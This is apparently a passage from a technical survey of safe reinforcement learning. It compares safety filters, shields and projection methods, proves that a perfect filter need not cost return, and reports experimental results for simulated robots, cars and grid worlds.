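Markgraf and colleagues tested all of these versions in four simulated tasks. In the first, the agent balances a pendulum, and in the second, it keeps a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. In the third, a point-like robot has to find the shortest way to a goal past three obstacles, at least one of which is always in the way. In the fourth, the agent controls a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low.

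They trained each version seven times and tried four weights for each remedy, from 0.1 to 2. The table shows average returns for TD3, using the best weight for each remedy. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With reward penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
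| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks without a remedy, partly because several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it did about as well as the penalised environment version or better. The comparison somewhat favours the remedies, because each had four weights to choose from and the plain versions had none. The results also varied a lot, with most standard deviations in the navigation task between 16 and 23.

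The penalty critic did best on tasks where safety and performance go together, such as balancing, in which the best action is often well inside the safe set. In the navigation task, the shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so the best safe action is usually on the boundary of the safe set, and the distance loss moves the policy there directly.

The reward penalty made some agents over-conservative. In the building task, a weight of 1 reduced the number of corrections per test episode from 17.2 to zero but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. In the pendulum task, the TD3 agent needed almost no corrections even without a penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. The filter was the same in every case, so the loss came from the penalty. But in the quadrotor task, a weight of 2 reduced corrections from 194 to 46 and improved the return.

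A2C was even more sensitive to the penalty weight in the pendulum task. Its average return was −177.1 without a penalty, −24.6 with a weight of 0.5 and −156.4 with a weight of 2. The distance loss, applied to the average action, gave returns between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight.

In the navigation task, heavier penalties led to more corrections. For A2C, the average rose from 57 per episode with no penalty to 100 with a penalty weight of 2, while the return fell from −19.5 to −56.1. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this task to the conflict between performance and safety. Another possible reason is that a squared penalty is close to zero for a tiny correction, so an agent that stays pressed against an obstacle can need many corrections and still receive only a small total penalty. The published counts do not include the size of each correction, so this explanation cannot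 be tested from them.

Putting the filter in the policy also takes more computing time, because the software must differentiate through an optimisation problem. Training took about 3.6 times as long in the navigation task and 12 times as long in the quadrotor and building tasks. Markgraf and colleagues therefore call the plain environment version a strong baseline, especially where a good penalty weight is hard to find.

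An earlier comparison also supports this. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) tested methods for limiting actions on a range of simulated robots in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*. Treating the projection as part of the environment worked about as well as the specialised methods. Differentiating through the projection did not improve on this simple approach and could be very slow.

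### Filters that keep some of the signal

Lin and colleagues instead avoid the zero derivative by not differentiating the projection. Their method uses the critic's slope at the executed action to find a better direction, moves a small distance that way within the safe set, and trains the policy to output the result. In the one-dimensional example, the filter executes 1 and, according to the critic's slope, a lower action would be better. A step of 10% towards the other end of the safe range gives a target of 0.8, so the policy learns to propose 0.8 instead of 3.

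Kasaura and colleagues suggest replacing the closest-point rule with radial squashing, which shrinks all actions towards the centre of the safe set. In the example, this means executing $\tanh(u)$, so a proposal of 1.5 becomes 0.905 and a proposal of 3 becomes 0.995. The two actions now differ, but the slope at 3 is only about 0.01, so the learning signal there is very weak. Squashing also changes safe proposals, for instance from 0.5 to 0.46, and the policy has to learn to compensate. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same two drawbacks in a related method.

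Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the proposed action with the action of a known safe controller. The controller's share rises from 0 to 1 as the danger increases, and it starts to rise before the system reaches the boundary, which avoids an abrupt switch to the safe controller. When the share is one half, a change in the proposed action still has half its normal effect. In simulated tasks, the method performed as well as or better than other safe learning methods.

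*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft projection during training, which moves unsafe proposals only part of the way to the boundary. With a strength of $\kappa$, it keeps $1/(1+\kappa)$ of the signal perpendicular to the boundary. At $\kappa = 4$, the proposals of 1.5 and 3 become 1.1 and 1.4, and the projection keeps a fifth of the slope. An exact filter then corrects any action that is still unsafe before the robots move.

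They tested this on three simulated robots carrying a load together:

| Training | Successful episodes | Collision steps per 1,000 | Dropped loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | 16.0% |
| Exact filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 37.4% |
| Exact filter and soft projection | 67.7% | 1.4 | 25.6% |

The exact filter prevented nearly all collisions, but the robots succeeded less often and dropped the load more than twice as often. Soft projection restored the success rate to its earlier level even with the exact filter in place, which suggests that much of the loss came from how the robots had learned rather than from the safety limits. Drops remained more common than without a filter. Soft projection also reduced correction size by 85.2%. When Li and colleagues removed it after training, the average correction was 0.13, compared with 0.21 for policies trained without it, so the policies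 had learned part of the safety rule.

*A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) also reports a benefit from joint training, in a simulated car changing lanes at 80 to 90 km/h. With the policy alone, the car strayed up to 0.46 metres from its path. Adding a differentiable safety layer without joint training raised the maximum deviation to 1.87 metres, while joint training reduced it to 0.34. With a fixed, non-differentiable filter, the car failed the manoeuvres, with errors above 3 metres. The experiment does not include a policy trained with that fixed filter, so it does not show whether the gain came from the gradients or just from training with a filter.

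### Training a walking robot to anticipate its filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) combines a learned safety critic with a projection that needs no optimisation software. The paper's simulated four-legged robot often falls several time steps after the mistake that caused it, so the critic predicts whether the robot will stay up over a fixed number of future time steps.

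The critic consists of five networks, and its estimate is the average of the most pessimistic 40% of their predictions. Falls become rare as the robot improves, so 80% of each training batch comes from a separate store of unsafe moments. This keeps the networks able to recognize falls, though it probably also makes them overestimate the risk.

The shield limits how fast the predicted safety may drop. With the published settings, if the current value is 0.9, an action must keep the next value at 0.7 or higher. The shield approximates this rule by a straight boundary, $a^\top u \ge c$, where $a$ is the slope of the predicted safety with respect to the action. The closest action that satisfies it has a simple formula:

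$$u^{\star} = u^0 + \frac{\left[c - a^\top u^0\right]_+}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\;a$$

Here $u^0$ is the proposed action, and the bracket is the amount by which it violates the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The term $\sigma^2/\lambda_s$ makes the correction smaller when the five networks disagree, so the shield is more lenient where the critic is less certain. This may avoid needless corrections, but it also weakens protection in unfamiliar situations.

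The robot learns with PPO, whose usual update does not pass gradients through the shield. Ju and colleagues add an anticipation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anticipate}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\mu_\theta(s) - T(u^0)\right\|^2\right]$$

In this formula, $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the policy's average action and $T(u^0)$ is the action the shield allows. The loss trains the policy to propose actions the shield would allow. It works for the same reason as the distance loss Markgraf and colleagues tested. Smaller corrections also help here because the straight-line approximation of the boundary is less accurate for large ones.

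Ju and colleagues compared their method with PPO alone and with PPO plus a shield based on a neural control barrier function, which looks only one step ahead. They trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with random errors in the robot's actions or with pushes twice as strong as in training. They report success and return only as curves. PPO alone failed quickly as action errors became more frequent. The one-step shield helped, but their method generally had the highest success rates.

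On flat ground with pushes, the new critic gave warning 30 steps (about 0.6 seconds) before a fall, compared with 12 steps for a predictor modelled on SafeFall, an earlier system for humanoid robots. The new critic missed fewer falls (8.0% compared with 16.8%) but raised more false alarms (7.4% compared with 1.6%). The reported accuracy was about 62% for both, which is too low to fit these error rates, so the measures probably have different definitions.

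With a horizon of one step, the shield often reacted too late. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and became too conservative, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate. Ju and colleagues recommend 25 steps, or half a second, although their list of settings gives 5.

They also compared two ways of predicting an action's effect. One used the simulator's standard physics to compute the next state. On uneven ground with strong pushes, it sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the robot was in little danger, so the shield made unnecessary corrections. The other learned the effects of actions from experience. It coped better with pushes but did worse when large action errors were frequent.

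None of the comparisons removes the anticipation loss, which has a weight of only 0.01 in training. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the robot's improvement came from learning to anticipate the shield and how much from the longer warning.

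## The proof that a permissive filter need not cost performance

Markgraf and colleagues left open whether a filter lowers the best return an agent can achieve. Oh and colleagues prove that it does not, provided the filter blocks only actions that are truly unsafe. They list several papers that describe hard safety constraints as an obstacle to learning, including Gros and colleagues' work on projection, and call this a misconception. Their theorem, posted in 2025 and published in revised form in 2026, is the strongest reply to the claim that gating makes agents perform worse, but it is narrower than the word "misconception" suggests.

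### The largest safe set

The theorem assumes the strict rule that the agent must never fail. Some states are not failures themselves but make failure unavoidable, such as when a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop. Oh and colleagues therefore work with $\Omega^*$, the largest set of non-failure states in which the agent always has an action guaranteed to keep it inside the set. They prove that no policy can guarantee avoiding failure if it starts outside $\Omega^*$.

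An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. Unlikely outcomes count too, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the set is unsafe. If $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the safe actions in state $s$, a perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \;\text{ for every proposal } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ if } a \text{ is already safe}$$

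The definition requires the filter to always output a safe action and never change one that was already safe. It does not specify which safe action should replace an unsafe one.

Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did when they trained their drone. In this filtered decision process, the policy may propose anything, and the next state and the reward are those of the executed action:

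$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a))$$

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three parts:

- **Safe learning.** Whatever policies the algorithm tries during training, the agent never leaves $\Omega^*$.
- **Convergence.** An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on the filtered one.
- **Optimality.** A policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the filtered process is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original one, if the same filter stays on.

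The proof assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. A safety critic that keeps learning alongside the policy breaks the last assumption, because the same proposed action can have different results early and late in training.

Safe learning follows step by step. The agent starts in $\Omega^*$, and each filtered action keeps it there.

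Convergence holds because the filtered process is an ordinary Markov decision process with bounded rewards, so an algorithm's existing convergence proof still applies if its conditions hold. Tabular Q-learning, for instance, has to keep trying every action in every state. With a perfect filter, it can meet this condition by proposing every action, including the fatal ones, without executing a fatal one. The convergence results that Oh and colleagues cite cover tables and other simple cases, but not the neural networks in their experiments.

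For optimality, the proof compares two equations. The best value in the filtered process satisfies

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\right] \right\}$$

and the best value among safe policies in the original process satisfies

$$V(s) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right] \right\}$$

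The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and the policy can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of executed actions, so they are the same equation. It has only one bounded solution, because applying the right-hand side to two candidate solutions reduces the gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its original size. The best values are therefore equal in every state of $\Omega^*$.

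### Four actions

An invented example with a single decision shows what the theorem does and does not guarantee. Actions A, B and C are safe and give rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Action D is fatal. The table lists the reward for each proposed action under three filters.

| Proposal | Perfect filter, replaces D with A | Perfect filter, replaces D with C | Stricter filter, replaces C with B and D with A |
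|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best possible | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both perfect filters leave the best value at 3. The stricter filter never lets the agent execute C, so no policy can exceed a value of 2, however long the agent trains.

When the filter replaces D with C, proposing D earns the same return as proposing C. An agent that settles on D earns 3 with the filter on but dies as soon as someone turns it off. When the filter replaces D with A, proposing D lowers the agent's return by 2, so an agent that learns the task well stops proposing it. The theorem applies to both filters, but it guarantees only the return of the policy and filter together and implies nothing about the policy alone.

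A filter can be overly cautious without lowering performance. For example, a filter that blocked A instead of C would still leave the best value at 3. The filter only has to allow one best safe policy, but designers rarely know in advance which actions that policy takes.

### Finding the safe set

Control engineers compute $\Omega^*$ with reachability analysis, which works out how bad things will get from each state if the agent does its best to stay safe. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a harm function $h(s)$ that is positive in failure states, such as how far a robot has entered a forbidden area. If action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, then

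$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\left\{ h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a') \right\}$$

This value is the worst harm that will ever occur if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. The action is safe if the value is zero or less. Because the value is calculated for the safest possible continuation, a poor policy cannot make a safe action look dangerous, as it can with SQRL's critic.

Programs can solve the equation on a grid, but only up to about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points. Their simulated car has 40 observations in one task and 72 in the other, so they trained neural networks to approximate the solution.

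### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle without crossing the surrounding wall.

They first trained a fallback policy only to avoid failure, along with its safety value function, for 2 million steps. They used these to build two filters. The value-based filter compares the learned safety value with a threshold and switches to the fallback if the proposed action looks unsafe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback. It allows the action only if the car comes to a safe stop, because a stopped car stays safe in these tasks.

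The value-based filter can allow unsafe actions and block safe ones. The rollout-based filter never allows an unsafe action if its simulation is exact, but it blocks a safe action whenever the learned fallback fails to stop in time and a better fallback would have succeeded.

The task policies then trained with SAC, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, with five random seeds. Oh and colleagues compared them with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the average cost at each policy update. They report the results as curves:

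| | Violations in task training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | none | about the same as SAC | highest |
| Value-based filter | some, but fewer than SAC or CPO | about the same as SAC | at least as high as SAC |
| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower, but caught up with longer training | very low, then similar to SAC with longer training |

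On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter also learned much faster than the others. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near a wall causes many crashes without a filter, so the filter saves the agent a lot of wasted exploration. The filter made less difference to learning speed on Goal, where the car can often reach the target without going near an obstacle.

The theorem does not predict the filtered agent's higher return on Circle, because an unfiltered agent could in principle learn the same safe policy and match that return. SAC's curve had levelled off at a worse policy, which suggests that the filter helped the agent find a better one. The comparison with CPO is less informative because CPO's networks had 64 units per layer instead of 256.

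The value-based filter's results partly reflect tuning, because Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for each task and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations. The violation counts also exclude the fallback's training, which took 20 times as many steps as training on the Goal task and 13 times as many as on Circle. A designer can reuse the fallback for other tasks in the same environment, but training it requires a simulator in which it can fail safely.

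### A task with a known optimum

Nobody knows the best safe return in the driving tasks, so the experiments cannot show how close the agents came to it. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler task where it is known. An object moves along a line with limited acceleration and has to stay between −1 and 1, while the reward draws it towards −2 or 2.

| Controller | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
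| Known best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO trained with an exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a learned filter | −220.64 | 100% |
| PPO trained with a cruder filter | −241.39 | 99.95% |

With the exact filter, the agent came within 0.03 points of the optimum, as the theorem predicts. The learned filter reduced the return by about 0.6% and the cruder one by 10%. The cruder filter does not account for the acceleration limit, so it miscalculates when the object has to brake. Loosening this filter raised the return to −187.46, but then no episode was safe.

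Zhang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not cover their learned filter, because the filter only approximates a perfect one. They tested it on a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk without entering protected areas. The filtered robot stayed out of those areas in 99.95% of episodes, compared with 80.37% for an unfiltered robot, and earned 97% of the unfiltered robot's return. The 3% loss may come from the safety rule, the filter's errors or both. Measuring how much each contributes would require knowing the best return the humanoid could earn safely.

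### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best policy that never fails, so it leaves out any performance lost to the safety rule itself. In the earlier example of the short route and the detour, a perfect filter forbids the short route even at a 1% risk of a crash, and the agent earns 6 instead of 9.4. This difference does not count as a loss under the theorem. If the rule in Brorholt and colleagues' gravity task had no exceptions, the 10.5 points lost with the oracle shield would not count either.

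The theorem also does not apply if $\Omega^*$ is empty. This can happen if wind strength follows a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so every action carries a tiny chance of disaster. Oh and colleagues have in mind systems with disturbances of limited size.

The result is also asymptotic. It describes what happens as training brings the policy closer to the best one, but does not estimate how long this takes. Oh and colleagues leave that question to future work. A projection that removes the policy's gradients can stop a particular algorithm from reaching the best return, even if it leaves that return unchanged.

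Finally, the filter has to be present both during training and afterwards. When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy without passing its actions through the filter's dynamics, its return on a car task was 8.96 instead of 19.20, even though the filter was on during testing.

*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two-player games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither could gain by switching to any other safe policy in the original game. The guarantee does not cover an opponent willing to take risks.

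Its experiments used a game in which two four-legged robots try to cross each other's line, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Robots trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games and avoided violations in 90.0%. Adding the filter only after training raised the safety rates of other robots by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding the filter after training cut one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its safety rate stayed at about 69%.

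### How much an imperfect filter can cost

*Turning Safety into Competence* names guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem. Related results cover parts of it. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) bounds the return that a fixed policy $\pi$ can lose when a filter turns it into $\tilde\pi$:

$$\text{loss of return} \;\le\; \gamma\,\epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar\delta}\,\big/\,(1-\gamma)^2$$

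Here $\epsilon$ is the most that one action's value can differ from the policy's average, and $\bar\delta$ limits how far the filter changes the policy's action probabilities, in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of about $14{,}000\,\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\delta}$. But the loss can never exceed $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 100\,\epsilon$, so the bound is useful only if $\bar\delta$ is below about 0.00005. If a policy draws its actions from a continuous range and the filter moves many unsafe proposals to the same boundary point, the divergence is infinite. The bound also ignores adaptation through training.

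Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, analyse a gate that starts out too cautious and becomes more permissive as the agent learns. Their method, SOOPER, is for CMDPs with a cost budget $d$, so it does not forbid every failure. It needs a fallback policy that already respects the budget, for example one trained in a simulator. The agent may take an action only if

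$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, \hat{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode and $\hat{Q}_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the fallback. If the check fails, the fallback controls the rest of the episode. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty about the environment, so the gate intervenes too often at first.

Wendl and colleagues measure the price of this caution by regret, the total return lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best policy within the budget. They prove that, with high probability, SOOPER respects the budget in every episode and

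$$R(N) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

The quantity $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, the average loss per episode would shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a hundred times as many episodes would cut it to a tenth. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound guarantees a shrinking average only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$. This condition holds for very smooth dynamics, where similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

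### Loss from the gate and loss from learning

The proof splits the regret into two sums:

$$R(N) \le \sum_{n=1}^{N} \underbrace{\left(J(\pi^*) - J(\bar\pi^*_n)\right)}_{\text{unnecessary fallbacks}} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} \underbrace{\left(\tilde{J}(\tilde\pi^*) - \tilde{J}(\pi_n)\right)}_{\text{imperfect learning}}$$

The loss from unnecessary fallbacks compares the best policy running without the gate, $\pi^*$, with the same policy running under the gate in episode $n$, $\bar\pi^*_n$. Under Oh and colleagues' rule, a perfect filter would make this loss zero because it would never change the actions of a safe policy. The loss from imperfect learning compares the current policy, $\pi_n$, with the best one, $\tilde\pi^*$, in a version of the task that ends when the gate intervenes.

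Wendl and colleagues bound the loss from unnecessary fallbacks by the model's uncertainty divided by a safety margin. The margin is the smallest budget that would remain if the best policy handed control to the fallback. If the best policy nearly uses up the budget, false alarms are more frequent, and the model has to become more accurate before they stop. The agent earns a bonus for visiting places where the model is unsure, which helps reduce the uncertainty. This bonus also counteracts the loop in which an overestimating critic keeps the agent away from the data that would correct it.

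The proof still has to deal with actions that the gate blocks. It assumes that the fallback adds random noise to its own actions, so that it has some chance of trying anything. The bound then includes a factor of

$$e^{D^2/(2\sigma_a^2)}$$

where $D$ is the width of the action range and $\sigma_a$ is the size of the noise. For actions between −1 and 1 and noise of 0.2, this is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The theorem therefore shows that the loss per episode eventually shrinks under its assumptions, but gives no realistic estimate of how many episodes that takes. Nor does the argument carry over to a rule without exceptions, since a fallback that might try any action would sometimes try a fatal one.

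A poor fallback can also lower the return permanently. Suppose the budget is 1, and halfway through an episode the best policy has used 0.6 and would use another 0.3, which keeps it within the budget. If the fallback would use 0.7 from the same point, the gate calculates a total of 1.3 and intervenes. A better model of the environment does not help, because the estimate for the fallback is already correct. Wendl and colleagues avoid this case in their main theorem by assuming that the fallback never has a higher expected cost than the best policy. Without that assumption, they say, SOOPER converges to the best policy it can reach safely with the given fallback.

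SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks where the fallback came from a simulator with different dynamics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, it earned roughly twice the fallback's reward and stayed within the limit throughout training. The versions tested used neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

SOOPER's training method probably contributes to these results. The policy trains in a learned model, where an episode ends if the gate would intervene, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the fallback would have earned from that point. The penalty for an intervention is therefore roughly the return the agent would really lose, whereas the Snake experiments needed a hand-chosen penalty of 100. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, agents continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

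In another comparison, SOOPER learned faster than SAILR, an earlier method whose fallback was to brake. Both methods started from the same trained policy and had to reach a smaller target than the one it was trained on, and both stayed within the limit. The braking fallback may not be the only reason SAILR was slower, because the two methods also use different rules for intervening.

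## Telling the policy how many steps it is from danger

The gates in the preceding sections can all overrule the policy. Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), which Mani and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead leaves every choice to the policy and adds to its observations a forecast of how many steps away the next unsafe state is likely to be. An agent that can tell dangerous states from safe ones should need less caution overall.

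### Early accidents and lasting caution

Mani and colleagues attribute much over-conservative behaviour to primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences, which damages the rest of its learning. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their most extreme test, they updated a simulated four-legged robot's networks 100,000 times on 100 steps of its experience before resuming normal training. Almost a million steps later, the robot had still not recovered.

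An untrained agent acts almost at random, so its first experiences include many accidents. Mani and colleagues argue that the penalties for these accidents make the agent overestimate risk, so it stops exploring and settles on a policy that is safe but achieves little.

This stretches the original meaning of the term. Nikishin and colleagues took the stored experience of an agent that had failed to learn its task and gave it to a fresh copy of the same agent. The copy learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the first agent had failed to learn from them. An overly cautious agent has the further problem that it stops visiting the places where it could collect useful data.

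The difference affects the remedy. Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part or all of the agent's networks to random values but kept its stored experience, which improved performance on video games and simulated robots. When Mani and colleagues tried resets, their agent failed much more often and performed little better. A reset erases what the networks have learned about danger, and a fresh network can't easily learn a route to the goal from data in which the agent rarely reached it.

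Mani and colleagues also used CPO, which limits average cost at each policy update, to train a simulated hand to turn a pen without dropping it, and they varied the cost limit. Stricter limits led to fewer drops and worse performance, and at a limit of 0.01 the hand stopped moving. They describe this as overfitting to early penalties, but the limit itself could explain it. The maximum cost of an episode is 1, so a limit of 0.01 allows a drop in about one episode in a hundred, and an unskilled hand may be able to meet that limit only by keeping still.

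### An island with and without a distance to the water

Island Navigation, a small grid world, gives clearer evidence. It comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of simple environments for testing the safety of learning agents. The agent is a robot that has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, which would break it. The original version already gave the agent its distance to the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

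Mani and colleagues made four maps with different coastlines, starting points and goals, and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a route. Their agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. It observed an image of the whole map and earned a reward only at the goal. Entering the water brought a heavy penalty and ended the episode. One version of the agent also received the distance to the water.

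The agent without the distance learned about equally low values for every action in every state. It could not stand still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until the episode timed out after 100 steps. The agent with the distance learned low values for squares next to the water and high values for squares three steps inland. It explored more of the island and learned the best route.

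The agent could in principle have worked out the distance from the image, but this is hard to learn because moving the robot one square barely changes the image. A network that lowers its estimate for a square by the water will probably lower it for squares inland as well. The distance is a single number that separates these cases and means the same on all four maps, so the agent can learn about the whole coast from a few falls at distance 1.

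This experiment used exact distances, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have. SRPL therefore learns a substitute from the agent's own accidents.

### Labelling an episode

The substitute is a neural network that Mani and colleagues call the steps-to-cost model. After each episode, a program labels every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before reaching an unsafe state. The largest possible label is a fixed number of steps, the safety horizon $H_s$. States further from danger get the label $H_s$, and so does every state in an episode where the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

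Suppose a car collides on its eighth move and the horizon is 6. To keep the forecast short, the model groups the labels into bins, in this case of two steps each:

| Moves made so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves until the collision | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Label | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bin | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

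The same state can have different labels in different episodes. Suppose the position the car reached after six moves has come up ten times in total. The car collided within two moves in two of those cases, after three or four moves in three, and later or not at all in the other five. The best forecast for this position is then a probability of 0.2 for the nearest bin, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.5 for the furthest.

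The model learns such forecasts by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\nu) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbb{I}\left[\delta_\tau(s) = t\right]\,\log \mathfrak{S}^{\nu}_t(s)$$

Here $\delta_\tau(s)$ is the label of state $s$ in episode $\tau$, and $\mathfrak{S}^{\nu}_t(s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\nu$ assigns to label $t$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for all others, so only the probability of that label affects the loss. The loss is 1.61 if that probability is 0.2, and 0.69 if it is 0.5. Over many episodes, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies.

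The policy then receives the augmented state $\{s, \mathfrak{S}^{\nu}(s)\}$. For the car, this is its usual observations followed by the numbers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In the main experiments, the forecast had 10 or 20 numbers. The policy learns how to use them only from rewards and costs, as it does with its other observations.

A safety critic would reduce the forecast to a single number, which loses information about timing. A critic that doesn't discount assigns the same value to a 30% chance of a collision on the next move and a 30% chance of one twenty moves ahead. The driver has to brake at once in the first case but has time to change lanes in the second.

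The labels also depend on how the agent behaved when it collected them. Clumsy early driving makes harmless positions look dangerous, just as an untrained robot's falls can make a safety critic overestimate risk. Mani and colleagues train the model on experience from many recent policies, so that the data cover more states than the current policy visits, and discard the oldest experience when the memory is full. Because nothing blocks actions based on the forecast, the agent can still enter places that the model wrongly rates as dangerous, and the labels it collects there then correct the model.

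*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) had trained a similar network, a "fear model", to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of moves. That method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward in states that look dangerous, so the designer has to decide how much predicted danger should count, whereas in SRPL the policy learns how much weight to give it.

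### Results on four tasks

Mani and colleagues tested SRPL on four simulated tasks. In the first, a hand turns a pen to a target angle, and dropping it counts as a failure. In the second, a car drives through traffic, and each collision has a cost. The last two come from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In PointGoal1, a small robot has to reach a goal among hazards, and in PointButton1, it has to press buttons in the right order.

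They added the forecast to four existing on-policy methods and trained each version with five random seeds. The methods were CPO; TRPO-PID, a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty weight more steadily; CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and lowering cost; and Sauté RL, which already gives the policy its remaining cost budget. Each cell in the table gives the result without SRPL, then with it. For the last two tasks, cost is the average per 100 steps over all of training.

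| Measure | CPO | TRPO-PID | Sauté RL | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen: return | 4,154 → 7,176 | 4,809 → 5,963 | 3,831 → 4,094 | 7,893 → 8,800 |
| Pen: drops in training | 6,667 → 4,797 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 5,752 → 4,626 |
| Driving: success | 9% → 47% | 8% → 12% | 8% → 15% | 22% → 53% |
| Driving: cost in training | 2,715 → 1,997 | 2,471 → 2,001 | 10,170 → 8,682 | 2,966 → 2,889 |
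| PointGoal1: return | 6.25 → 11.63 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 7.49 → 10.49 |
| PointGoal1: cost | 1.61 → 1.49 | 1.09 → 1.07 | 1.08 → 1.05 | 1.58 → 1.51 |
| PointButton1: return | 0.91 → 2.21 | 0.15 → 1.38 | −1.45 → −1.01 | 1.47 → 3.12 |
| PointButton1: cost | 1.64 → 1.53 | 1.13 → 1.08 | 1.09 → 1.04 | 1.58 → 1.53 |

All 32 averages improved. Return and safety rose together, whereas a gate usually lowers return somewhat to improve safety. With CPO, return in the pen task rose by 73% and drops fell by 28%.

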